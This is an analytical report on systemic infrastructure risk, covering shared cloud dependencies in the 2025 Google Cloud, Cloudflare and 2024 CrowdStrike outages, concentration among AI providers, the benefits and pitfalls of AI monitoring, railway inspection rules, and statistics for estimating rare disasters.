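A badly designed circuit breaker can make a sell-off worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on two days in the first week, probably in part because investors hurried to sell before it closed. Regulators then suspended the rule.

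A pause also works only if traders learn something during it. Anand and colleagues suggest circuit breakers as a remedy for runs by AI investors but did not test them. In the false-commentary experiment, a pause would probably have done little unless someone corrected the commentary before trading resumed.

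## How can shared dependencies between digital services be found?

Digital suppliers with different owners and data centres can still share a source of failure, just as traders who seem to act independently can all be misled by the same false information.

Suppose an online shop takes card payments through one supplier and keeps a second as a standby. The first rents machines in a cloud region, a group of data centres in one area. The second owns its machines, but its software logs in through an identity service that runs in the same region. If the region fails, the shop can't take card payments through either supplier. The two suppliers might also run the same security software, or send their fraud checks to the same AI model.

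*Oh, What a Fragile Web We Weave* (2018) calls such an indirect link a *transitive dependency*. If one service depends exclusively on a second, which depends exclusively on a third, the first also depends on the third. The shop has no contract with the cloud company and may never learn its name. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026), a paper on keeping control of cloud systems during disruptions, argues that the services around the main cloud platform, such as identity brokers, security tools and AI models, are often a greater exposure than the platform itself.

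### How much a shared cause matters

Suppose each of two payment suppliers is down with probability p = 0.001, or about nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once with probability p², which is one in a million, or 32 seconds a year.

Now let β be the share of each supplier's failures that come from a cause they have in common. The probability that both are down is approximately:

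βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers separate faults that happen to overlap. If β is 10%, the sum is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one in 10,000. The shop then loses both suppliers for about 53 minutes a year, about 100 times as long as if their failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that two suppliers are both down | Chance that three are all down |
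|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

A third supplier with the same hidden dependency adds almost no protection. As with the data centres in Virginia, the shop can't see the shared cause in either supplier's own record, so it would have to compare the dates of their outages. If outages last an hour and β is 10%, the two would fail together about once a year, and the shop would soon see the pattern. If β is 1%, it might wait a decade for the first joint failure. A map of dependencies can reveal the risk before the suppliers fail together.

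Insurers face the same problem when one cloud failure could bring claims from many customers. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) therefore includes a term for the association between providers in its stress scenarios, and lists shared software, login systems, networks and outside services as reasons providers might fail together.

### From Google to Cloudflare to its customers

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 spread through a chain of this kind. Google uses a program called Service Control to check that each cloud request is authorised and within the customer's usage limits. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report.

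On 29 May, Google released new code for Service Control one region at a time, but nothing during the release triggered the faulty part. Two weeks later, the blank policy fields mentioned earlier triggered it. Google's database copied them around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty code within 40 minutes. In one large US region, the restarting programs then overloaded the database they all read from, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

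The failure reached Cloudflare through Workers KV, a storage service that many Cloudflare products use for settings and login information. Workers KV runs separately in each of Cloudflare's locations, but it relied on a central data store, part of which ran on an outside company's cloud. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, report that 90.22% of requests to Workers KV failed during an outage of 2 hours and 28 minutes. The effects spread through other products:

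- Cloudflare Access, which checks who people are before they open their company's software, failed every identity-based login. It refuses entry when it can't check an identity, which is a sensible security rule but turned a storage fault into a lockout.
- Workers AI, which runs AI models for customers, failed every request.
- An emergency override for disconnecting Cloudflare's device-security software stopped working, because it too depended on Workers KV.

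When the website host Craft Cloud had problems, its staff suspected Cloudflare from the start, according to Craft CMS's *Craft Cloud is experiencing issues* (2025). But the page didn't mention a failure at one of Cloudflare's own suppliers until nearly two hours later. That supplier was Google, so a shop with a website on Craft Cloud depended on Google through two other companies.

Direct customers of Google had trouble even if they had spread their work across several data centres. GitLab, which hosts software code, reports in *Incident Review: Google cloud outage causing multiple issues* (2025) that the fault hit all three zones it was using. Its engineers couldn't open a support case because Google's console was down. The handbook containing their emergency contacts was offline too, and their performance data became patchy because they stored it with Google. Google's status page also failed,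 so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began.

Outsiders struggled to tell which services had failed because of Google. Computing's *Google Cloud outage takes Cloudflare with it* lists dozens of services that users complained about, including Discord, Shopify and the AI company Anthropic, but complaints don't show why a service failed. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) had better evidence from automated tests, in which Spotify's servers kept replying that requests were unauthorised. This pointed to failed permission checks and ruled out a broken network.

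### One faulty update on 8.5 million computers

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 came from a shared product, the security software Falcon, which many large organisations install on their computers. CrowdStrike regularly sends those computers new rules for spotting attackers.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new type of rule had 21 inputs, while the program on each computer supplied only 20. The first rules of this type accepted any value for the last input, so the mismatch did no harm. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that needed the 21st value. The program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. An automatic check had approved the rule because the check was also designed for 21 inputs. CrowdStrike's Falcon software contains AI models, but these rules were separate from them.

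Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that CrowdStrike's faulty update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was greater than that share suggests because CrowdStrike's customers ran many critical services. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used internet scans to look for disruption at 2,232 US hospitals and found it at 759, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services disrupted, 239 were used directly in patient care, for example to view scans or monitor unborn babies.

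The scans show which systems stopped responding but not why, so some failures may have had other causes, but coincidence can't explain most of them. One set of connections to patient records failed 128 times that day, compared with an average of six times a day over the previous two weeks. Several of the largest laboratory companies also had delays, so a hospital that had never bought Falcon could still have waited for test results.

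### Five ways to map dependencies

The simplest method is for a company to send its suppliers a questionnaire about which services they rely on and keep the answers in a register, as some regulators now require. This can uncover dependencies that nobody could measure from outside, but suppliers may not know whom their own suppliers use.

*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports a survey of data-centre operators by the Uptime Institute, an industry research and certification body. Only 39% of 310 respondents said that their risk assessments covered systemic risk from third parties, compared with 83% for the operation of the data centre itself. Uptime had not asked this before, so there is no trend yet. The answers also don't show how thorough the assessments were, since an operator could say yes after checking only its direct suppliers.

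A software inventory lists the programs on a company's machines and each program's components. It would have shown a hospital which of its computers ran Falcon. But inventories often leave out the online services that a program calls while it runs, and those were the dependencies that mattered in the Google outage.

Researchers can measure some dependencies from outside, using public records of domain names, security certificates and network addresses. *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World* (2021) also examined what some service providers themselves depend on. On average, 30.3% of content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their users, depended on another company for DNS. Of the authorities that issue security certificates, 26.3% depended on another company's content delivery network. These figures are old, and the method detects only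 the publicly visible parts of a service. Before June 2025, for example, it would have shown websites at Cloudflare's addresses but not the storage behind Workers KV.

Traffic traces record which programs connect to each other. In *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF*, Trivedi and Pranava (2026) traced 20 small services they had built themselves. In three minutes, their tool identified all 20 and found 32 links between them. On a separate system running near its limit, however, tracing raised the median response time from 112 to 542 milliseconds.

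Traces also miss links that programs seldom use. If a program contacts a backup login service about once a month, at random, a three-minute trace has less than one chance in 10,000 of recording the contact, and a week-long trace has about one in five. Programs use some links only during an outage. A trace stops at the edge of the company's network, so it can show a connection to Cloudflare but not what Cloudflare connects to.

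In a controlled disconnection, engineers block a dependency and watch what stops working. This also tests whether the standby can take over. The test has to run longer than saved data can keep the service going. Railway's programs stayed reachable for about 15 minutes after Google suspended its account in May 2026, so a ten-minute test might have found nothing wrong. Disconnection also wouldn't expose a defect like the one in Falcon, which didn't involve losing a connection.

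The owner of a website on Craft Cloud could have tried all five methods and still missed the link to Google, because only Cloudflare and its supplier could observe it directly. The owner would have needed Cloudflare to tell Craft, and Craft to tell them.

### How concentrated are the suppliers?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each supplier's share. It equals 1 if one supplier has the whole market and 0.1 if ten have equal shares. By one common standard, a market above 0.25 is highly concentrated.

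AI agents often reach outside tools through servers that follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tested 179 of these servers and could reach 76, of which 65 were on Cloudflare's network. This gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 0.736, where 1 would mean that every server was on one network. The sample exaggerates the concentration, because 56 of the 76 came from a single registry that puts all its servers behind one domain. But at least nine of the other 20 were also on Cloudflare's network. If Cloudflare failed again as it did in 2025, many agents could lose access to their tools at once. Outsiders can't easily inspect these servers, since 63 of the 76 required a login.

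The AI models themselves come from a few companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%, which implies a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, of at least 0.21. It warns that a flaw at one of them could quickly reach every application built on its models, and that withdrawing a popular model could change the risks of many businesses at once. It also gives two reasons for less concern: each company offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and frequent updates give hidden flaws less time to build up.

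Many models are also derived from the same earlier models. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 90.1% of 109,211 models back to 161 originals. This is a different sort of dependency, because a company running its own copy of a model can carry on if the original developer goes offline, but the copy may have inherited the original's flaws.

A second AI provider therefore helps more with outages than with errors. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests measuring a bank's reliance on one provider by how much worse the best substitute from another provider performs. This is a useful test of whether the bank could switch, provided the bank also checks whether both providers use the same cloud. But *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that buying from several vendors does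 not spread the risk of an error in a model they all build on. Even separately developed models may process information in similar ways, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Ross and colleagues likewise concluded from their trading experiments that adding providers would not remove the main source of shared errors.

### Why maps stay incomplete

Suppliers have commercial reasons to keep their own suppliers secret. Hartman and Desai describe the June outage in unusual detail but never name the cloud company behind Workers KV. Outside analysts such as ThousandEyes identified it as Google.

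Dependency maps also go out of date. Workers KV originally stored its data with two cloud companies and could keep working if either failed. Robinson and Trautmann explain in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* that Cloudflare dropped one of them earlier in 2025 as a temporary step, knowing that this increased the risk. A customer's register that correctly listed two storage suppliers in 2024 could have been dangerously wrong by June 2025. After the outage, Cloudflare couldn't simply switch the old supplier back on, because the equipment for running both was gone and the code no longer worked properly.

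A complete map would also help attackers, because it would show them which component to disable for the greatest effect. One compromise is for suppliers to give their lists to a trusted third party, which tells each customer only where its own suppliers overlap. However, the third party then becomes a target itself.

### Is one large provider safer than several small ones?

Cloudflare dropped its second storage supplier because that supplier often had high error rates and the two copies of the data were hard to keep consistent. Cloudflare's software also read from whichever supplier was faster in each area, so mistakes in the slower copy could go unnoticed indefinitely. This was the weaker form of masking, in conventional software, because users got quick answers while nobody could be sure that the backup was sound.

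The common-cause calculation also supports the case for a large provider. If the two payment suppliers share 10% of their failures, a single provider ten times as reliable as either would do as well as both together. If switching between them also fails one time in ten, their combined downtime rises by 0.00009 (0.1 × 0.0009), and the large provider is clearly better. Donnellan and colleagues found that outages caused by third-party providers had become slightly less common since 2024, which fits this argument, although their figures don't compare large providers with small ones.

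For a single company, then, one excellent provider may well be the safer choice. The argument is weaker for a whole sector, as it was for utilities that share one forecast. A hospital that loses its computers can normally send patients elsewhere, but this is harder if a third of hospitals have the same problem on the same day.

Large providers can reduce this danger by releasing changes in stages. CrowdStrike now does this with new rules and lets customers decide when to install them. If it had sent the July 2024 rule to 1% of the affected computers first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Providers need to stage data as well as code. After its outage, Google promised to spread data such as the blank policy fields gradually, leaving time to detect problems.

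## Does AI monitoring make infrastructure safer on balance?

Releasing a change in stages helps only if someone notices the first failures. AI can be very good at detecting problems, which is the best reason to think it makes infrastructure safer. A good monitor reveals wear that automatic controls would otherwise hide.

### How a monitor makes wear visible

As a filter clogs in a cooling system that keeps a server room at 24°C, the controller opens a valve further to compensate, and the temperature stays the same. A temperature alarm doesn't sound until the valve is fully open, when little time is left to act. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can camouflage failures in this way.

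*Anomaly detection* compares each reading with the value that a model of normal operation predicts for the current conditions. Suppose the valve is normally 40% open at a given outdoor temperature and computing load, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. An opening of 55% is then five standard deviations above normal, even though the room is no warmer. A fixed alarm at 55% would be less useful because it would also go off on hot afternoons, when the valve should open that far.

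*Predictive maintenance* uses such changes to estimate when equipment will need repair. If the opening grows by three points a week, the valve will reach its limit in 15 weeks, so engineers can replace the filter on a quiet day. Norman's proposal that autopilots report when they correct more than usual relies on the same idea. Earlier warning of outside threats also helps, as with the more accurate hurricane forecasts described above.

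### Results from live trials

Some of the best evidence comes from Google's data centres. In *HardwareDx*, Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026) tested a learned model that diagnoses broken AI servers, which each have more than 100 replaceable parts. The model combines test results and error messages with a map of how the parts connect to identify the parts that are probably faulty. A technician reseats or replaces them, and the server goes back for testing.

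The researchers randomly assigned machines either to this model or to the existing system, which used hundreds of hand-written rules.

| | Nvidia H100 servers | Servers with Google's own TPU chips |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs compared | 225 | 2,567 |
| Fall in average repair time | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Approximate 95% confidence interval | 3% to 33% | 11% to 21% |
| Share of cases diagnosed automatically | 83.1% → 93.9% | 72.9% → 82.8% |

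These are an operator's own figures, but random assignment rules out many other explanations, such as one group having newer machines. The trial measured how fast servers returned to work, not whether large failures became rarer. It also shows how quickly human experts can lose opportunities to practice, since the share of H100 server cases left for them fell by nearly two-thirds, from 16.9% to 6.1%.

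Vendors' headline figures are harder to interpret. Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* credits a newer system for predicting and repairing server faults with cutting reboots by more than 36%. Without a comparison like Google's, such a figure could include the effect of better hardware.

### Fewer outages, but perhaps not fewer serious ones

The Uptime Institute asks data-centre operators each year whether they have had an impactful outage in the past three years. Donnellan and colleagues report that the share saying yes fell from 74% in 2020 to 50% in 2025. It was 47% in the institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026). The fall since 2020 is far too large to be sampling error.

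Operators who say yes also rate their worst outage on a five-point scale, and the top two points are "serious" and "severe". Multiplying the two results gives the share of all operators who had an outage that bad:

| Survey | Had an impactful outage | Of those, serious or severe | Share of all operators | Approximate number of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 53% | 9% | 4.8% | 37 of 768 |
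| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 5.0% | 38 of 754 |
| 2026 | 47% | 10% | 4.7% | 34 of 715 |

The serious rate did not visibly fall, but these numbers are too small to show that it stayed the same. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the change from 2024 to 2025 would run from a fall of 1.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.4, so the true rate could have dropped by two-fifths or risen by half. Each survey also covers three years, about two of which overlap with the previous survey, so a sudden change would show up only gradually.

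The survey has other limits:

- Larger and newer data centres make up more of the sample each year, so the average could improve even if no individual site did.
- Operators judge severity themselves, and an outage that seemed serious in 2015 might seem minor now.
- An operator with five serious outages counts the same as an operator with one.
- The questions mainly concern failures of data centres, so a software failure like Amazon's in October 2025 may not count.

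Outages seem to be getting more expensive. The share of significant or worse outages that cost at least $100,000 rose from 57% in 2025 to 71% in 2026, although these figures are based on only 94 and 77 answers, and inflation explains some of the increase.

Cloud services show a similar split between ordinary and extreme results. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) reports that the worst cases got worse even as availability improved. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure both had outages across many regions, which probably stopped applications even where customers had planned to switch regions. Parametrix, which insures against outages, reports a 28% fall in total downtime in its *Cloud Outage Risk Report 2025*. But its *Critical Cloud Outage Events Down in 2025, But Outage Risk Remains Significant* describes the AWS outage in October 2025 as the biggest event the company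 had recorded. Such events are rare, so one exceptional year can't establish a trend.

None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. In a separate Uptime survey, 53% of operators named monitoring and analytics among their most effective recent investments, the most common choice, but these are opinions and cover conventional tools as well as AI. Most operators in the 2026 survey did not expect AI tools to reduce outages. Donnellan and colleagues note that distributed systems may absorb some disruptions, making them less visible as outages. The figures are therefore consistent with both real improvement and masking. The evidence for better everyday reliability is much stronger than the evidence about serious failures.

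### When acting on an alarm does harm

Every repair carries some risk. In November 2025, a mistake during maintenance of a cooling system caused an 11-hour outage that disrupted trading at CME, a large futures exchange. Monitoring can make equipment safer by showing when a repair is unnecessary, but false alarms make it less safe by prompting repairs it doesn't need.

Let p be the chance that a machine is about to fail, r the share of coming failures that the monitor catches, f the share of healthy machines that it wrongly flags, and h the chance that an unnecessary repair breaks a healthy machine. If all failures are equally bad and a correct alarm always prevents one, acting on alarms prevents more failures than it causes when:

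rp > f(1 − p)h

Suppose a monitor prevents 90% of impending failures and raises false alarms on 2% of healthy machines, and the work done in response to a false alarm has a 2% chance of causing a failure. If 100 of 10,000 machines are about to fail, the monitor prevents 90 failures and causes about four. If only one is about to fail, it prevents 0.9 failures on average and still causes about four. The break-even point is about one failing machine in 2,250. The same monitor can therefore work very well for common wear but cause more failures than it prevents when a fault is very rare, unless staff first confirm the alarm with a harmless test.

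Fire protection may offer a real example of monitoring that causes outages, though with conventional detectors. Donnellan and colleagues found that the share of outages caused by fire-suppression systems rose by six percentage points in a year, and suggest that accidental activation may be one reason. The finding rests on only 96 answers, so the rise amounts to about six cases.

### When the monitor loses its evidence

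When operators act on a monitor's warnings to prevent failures, it becomes harder to check whether the warnings were right. *Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?* (Li, Ma et al., 2024) describes this problem at Microsoft. When a model predicts that a server will fail, engineers move its work elsewhere or restart it, so nobody learns whether the server would have failed. If engineers count every such prediction as correct when they train the next version, its training data will include the earlier model's false alarms, labelled as real failures.

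The researchers retrained models weekly on data from Azure servers and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a model catches most failures and raises few false alarms. The score fell from 78.22% to 57.46% over four weekly test periods. Changes in the servers themselves may explain part of the fall, but accuracy also declined on two public sets of disk records. A training method that treats unverified predictions as uncertain recovered some of the loss.

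A fault can also disable the monitor that should report it. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026), a test of anomaly-detection methods, includes 46 experiments in which researchers deliberately stopped storage programs. In 16 of them, the failure triggered a bug in the server's own monitoring software, which then discarded other readings. As with the silent alarms in Ohio in 2003, operators can mistake missing data for normal operation. A second monitor on separate equipment can raise an alarm when the readings stop.

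### Replacing track inspectors

American railways are now testing the replacement of some human inspection with automated monitoring. In December, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) let railways cut visual track inspections from twice a week to once a week if they also measure the track's geometry automatically at least once a month. The industry had asked to cut visual inspections to twice a month. The measuring equipment detects faults such as rails too far apart or uneven, and it doesn't have to use AI.

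Whether this is a good trade depends on how long each kind of defect is detectable before it becomes dangerous. If that period is D days and inspections happen every T days, an inspection catches the defect in time with probability D/T, up to a maximum of 1. The figures below are invented and assume that every inspection finds every detectable defect.

| | Slow shift in the rails | Fast-growing damage to fasteners |
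|---|---|---|
| Warning time for the machine | 40 days | none |
| Warning time for an inspector | 3 days | 5 days |
| Caught by inspectors twice a week | 86% | 100% |
| Caught by weekly inspectors and a monthly machine | 100% | 71% |

Here the new arrangement is better only if slow shifts make up more than two-thirds of dangerous defects. Adding the machine and keeping both weekly inspections would be at least as good in every case but cost more.

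As a safeguard, the regulator requires the railway to return to twice-weekly inspections if automated measurement finds more than two defects per 100 miles, or more than 0.1 of the most serious kind. It also forbids railways from lowering speed limits just before a measurement to reduce the count, then raising them again without repairing anything. But the defect limits cover only geometry, so a rise in damaged fasteners would not automatically restore the twice-weekly inspections. The regulator can pause the arrangement for other safety reasons, including derailments.

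Earlier trials do not settle whether fewer visual inspections are safe. The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* reports that the railways believe safety improved in tests even when people inspected only twice a month. The regulator concluded more cautiously that automated measurement had shown potential benefits. The regulator notes that several railways in the trials never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their results can't show that going below it is safe.

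The track workers' union BMWED, which opposes the change, gives its reading of the first month's data in *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026). People found about 3,573 defects and automated inspection about 454. People inspected more often and looked for more kinds of defect, so the counts don't show how much better they are at finding defects, but they do suggest that automated measurement can't replace them. The union also says that one railway left more than 1,000 miles unmeasured, and that three derailments occurred on another's track in just over a month. The derailments are hard to interpret without a figure for similar track under the old rules.

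### Lower risk or a different risk?

AI monitoring lowers risk when it gives earlier warning of failures that matter, staff have the time and parts to respond, and the organisation keeps the checks that catch what the monitoring misses. If the organisation uses the improvement to justify fewer inspections or spare parts, it may only replace one risk with another.

Wen and colleagues list lower spending on spare capacity among the benefits of faster repairs. If 60 servers break each day and repairs take five days, 300 are out of service at any time, and a company with 400 spares has 100 left over. If AI diagnosis cuts repair time by 16%, only 252 servers are out, so the company can give up 48 spares and still have 100 left over.

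With this saving, the margin depends on the diagnostic software. If the software fails and repairs take five days again, only 52 spares remain. Google's system falls back on the old hand-written rules, which is a sensible precaution as long as engineers keep them up to date.

### Telling safety from masking

When a company inspects its equipment less often, a fall in reported defects could mean that there are fewer defects or that fewer are being found. The company can check by sending inspectors to a random sample of the equipment that its monitor classifies as healthy, both before and after it cuts inspections. If 2% of the sample is faulty both times, the monitor is probably catching the faults that inspectors used to find. If the figure rises to 5% while reported defects fall, the falling count is masking a rise in undetected faults.

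The railway regulator can make a similar check by running its own measuring vehicles over the same track. It also requires monthly figures on derailments, missed inspections, and the defects that people and machines each find. Railways choose their own start dates, so analysts can compare track under the new rules with similar track still under the old ones. Comparing each line only with its own past would be misleading, because derailments were already falling. According to a letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2025), the freight derailment rate fell 18% in the previous year.

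Random assignment would be better still, and cloud companies have shown that it is practical. *Deoxys* (2024) describes a trial of the Microsoft system of that name, which decides how to treat unhealthy servers. The trial covered about a third of the company's cloud machines for more than two months. The same approach could solve the problem that Li and colleagues found. If engineers left a small random share of flagged, low-risk machines alone, they would learn how many of the monitor's predictions were right.

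## What can a record with few failures say about rare disasters?

Inspections and randomised trials can show whether a monitor misses ordinary faults, but they can't measure the risk of a once-a-century disaster. To judge that risk, companies often cite a long record without such a disaster. Such a record rules out some failure rates, but fewer than most people would expect.

### Ten years without a disaster

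Suppose large failures happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The probability of having none in n years is:

e^(−λn)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this probability to 5% and solve for λ:

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After ten years without a failure, this upper bound is 0.3 failures a year, or nearly one every three years. If the true rate were any higher, a decade without failures would have had less than a 5% chance. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out a risk above 3%, but not a risk of 2%.

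Showing that a system has fewer than one disaster per hundred years takes about 300 system-years without a disaster, where a system-year is one system running for one year. A single power grid would need a clean record going back to 1726. The same requirement applies to systems that people run by hand, so it is no reason to prefer manual control.

The calculation assumes a constant rate, but growing fragility would make the rate rise. If the rate starts at zero and rises steadily for ten years, a decade without a disaster is compatible with a current rate of up to 0.6 a year. This is twice the usual bound, because the system was hardly at risk in the early years.

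Software updates also break the assumption. If a company replaced its control software two years ago and the old version's record is no guide to the new one, n is 2 and the bound is 1.5 failures a year. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a recommendation of a million hours of operation and a record of even minor changes for the two highest safety levels in industrial control. A million hours is about 114 years. Without any failures, that would only show a rate below one failure in 38 years, provided the changes made no difference to safety.

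### Extrapolating from smaller failures

A company with no disasters has usually had plenty of smaller failures, and *extreme value methods* use these to estimate the risk of larger ones. The analyst chooses a threshold u and keeps only the events above it. If y is the amount by which an event exceeds u, the analyst fits a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. Very large events are more common when ξ is larger. Mathematicians have proved that, under fairly general conditions, excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow this distribution. With a higher threshold, the fit reflects the very largest events better but uses fewer events.

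*Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) applied a simple version to outage records from five US electricity utilities. In this version, the probability that a large event costs more than c is (c/u)^(−α), where α is 1/ξ. At one utility, α was 0.75. About 35 events a year cost more than $2.40 for each customer it served, and the worst in 11 years cost $3,523 per customer.

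How often should this utility expect an event ten times as costly as its worst so far? The formula gives:

35 × (35,230/2.40)^(−0.75) ≈ 0.026 a year

That is about once in 38 years, but the 95% confidence interval for α runs from 0.68 to 0.83, which gives a range of 19 to 82 years. The range is this wide even though the utility had data on 384 large events.

The average cost is even harder to estimate. The fitted distribution has an infinite average when α is 1 or less, as it was for four of the five utilities. Real blackouts have some maximum cost, so the true average is finite, but Ahmad and Dobson calculate that these four utilities would need at least 100 times as many events to estimate it as precisely as they can estimate the average logarithm of cost. This is a serious problem for expected shortfall, which averages the worst outcomes. Ahmad and Dobson recommend reporting how often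 large events happen, together with α or the average logarithm.

Extrapolation also fails if the largest events have different causes from the smaller ones, a possibility that *Characterization of the frequency of extreme events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution* discusses. The choice of distribution also affects the results. For the Pueblo Dam in Colorado, *Effects of Mixed Distribution Statistical Flood Frequency Models on Dam Safety Assessments* (2021) found that switching from the officially recommended flood model to a better-fitting one changed the dam's safety classification. Even that model underestimated the size of the great flood of 1921.

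### What automatic repair does to the estimate

Automation changes which events appear in the record. Suppose that, without automation, a system would have 1,000 events per century larger than size 10, 100 larger than size 100, and ten larger than size 1,000. Events become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, so an analyst whose record is too short to include an event above 1,000 can use the first two numbers to predict the third.

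| What automation does | Events above 10 | Events above 100 | Predicted above 1,000 | Actual above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Removes every event below 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Removes 90% of events from 10 to 100 | 190 | 100 | 53 | 10 |
| Removes 90% of events from 100 to 1,000 | 919 | 19 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Makes a third of events from 100 to 1,000 grow past 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 40 |

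In the second row, the prediction is still right because the analyst never used events below 10. But the analyst has lost early information. Without automation, there would be about 100 events above size 1 each year, so a doubling to 200 would be obvious. Automation leaves only about ten a year, and a count that averages ten reaches 15 or more by chance in about one year in 12.

The next two rows show that the bias can go either way. Disasters look more likely than they are when automation removes mainly smaller events, and 25 times rarer than they are when it stops most medium-sized events but not the largest. Emergency controls on a power grid could have the second effect if they start only in a serious disturbance and are overwhelmed in an extreme one. A full generalised Pareto fit would give different numbers, and an analyst who plotted the events might notice the gap in medium-sized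 events.

The last row is the most worrying, because the visible counts don't change. Automation might have this effect if it used up the spare capacity that once stopped medium-sized failures from spreading. At 40 per century, the extra disasters would show up within a few years. If they were a hundred times rarer, nobody would learn of the change from the record for centuries.

Wildfires offer a close parallel. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations of thousands of fires under identical conditions, with and without firefighting. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area with the most aggressive firefighting, compared with 4% without any. This happened simply because firefighters can put out mild fires more easily. The researchers distinguish this filtering from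 a slower effect, in which unburned fuel builds up and makes later fires worse.

A record dominated by a few huge failures is therefore weak evidence that automation has made huge failures more likely. Firefighting still reduced the total area burned in the simulation. Similar filtering could explain why the Uptime Institute's surveys show fewer outages but no clear fall in serious ones.

### Counting the faults that automation absorbs

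The most direct remedy is to count the faults that automation corrects. Banks have a similar problem because they often record only losses above a minimum amount. Luo, Shevchenko and Donnelly (2007) show in *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty* that a bank underestimates its extreme annual losses if it treats such a record as complete. Accounting for the missing losses avoids this bias in large samples, but the estimates can still have large errors.

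Hadley, Joe and Nolde (2018), in *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk*, tested how much it would help to have a count of hidden losses. They simulated 14 years of losses and hid the smallest 20%. Estimates based only on the visible losses put the hidden share at 40% on average, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Adding the number of hidden losses, but not their sizes, brought the average estimate to 20% and the standard deviation to one percentage point. Much of this gain is unsurprising, since the count nearly determines the hidden share, and the test didn't measure whether forecasts of extreme losses improved. But keeping a count takes little effort, and it would at least show whether faults are becoming more common.

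It is hard to judge how bad an infrastructure fault would have been if it had not been corrected. For example, engineers restarted the Azure servers before anyone could tell whether they would fail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the same difficulty with self-driving cars. A safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't show that it needed to brake, so analysts have to estimate what would have happened if it hadn't, and the answer depends on their model.

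The log also needs to separate false alarms from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that a failure log without this distinction can lead analysts to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to use it cautiously.

### Combining the record with other evidence

Engineers usually have evidence about a system beyond its failure record, such as design reviews and tests. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, developed by Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and other reliability researchers, combines this evidence with the record. Engineers need to state only a partial belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000 years", whereas ordinary Bayesian methods require a probability for every possible failure rate, which few engineers could justify. The conservative method then uses the least favourable set of probabilities that fits the stated belief.

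Let θ be the engineers' confidence that the rate is no higher than ε, and suppose they want to show that it is below a less demanding limit p. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε with probability θ. Otherwise it is just above p, which is high enough to make the claim false but as hard as possible to detect. After n years without a failure, their confidence in the claim is at least:

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

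With θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.01, the engineers need about 75 clean years to reach 95% confidence in a rate below one in a hundred years. If they start with only 10% confidence in the design, they need about 520. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern for self-driving cars. To show that they are as safe as human drivers, the cars must travel 69 million miles without a death if prior confidence is strong, and 476 million if it is weak. The 3/n rule gives 275 million.

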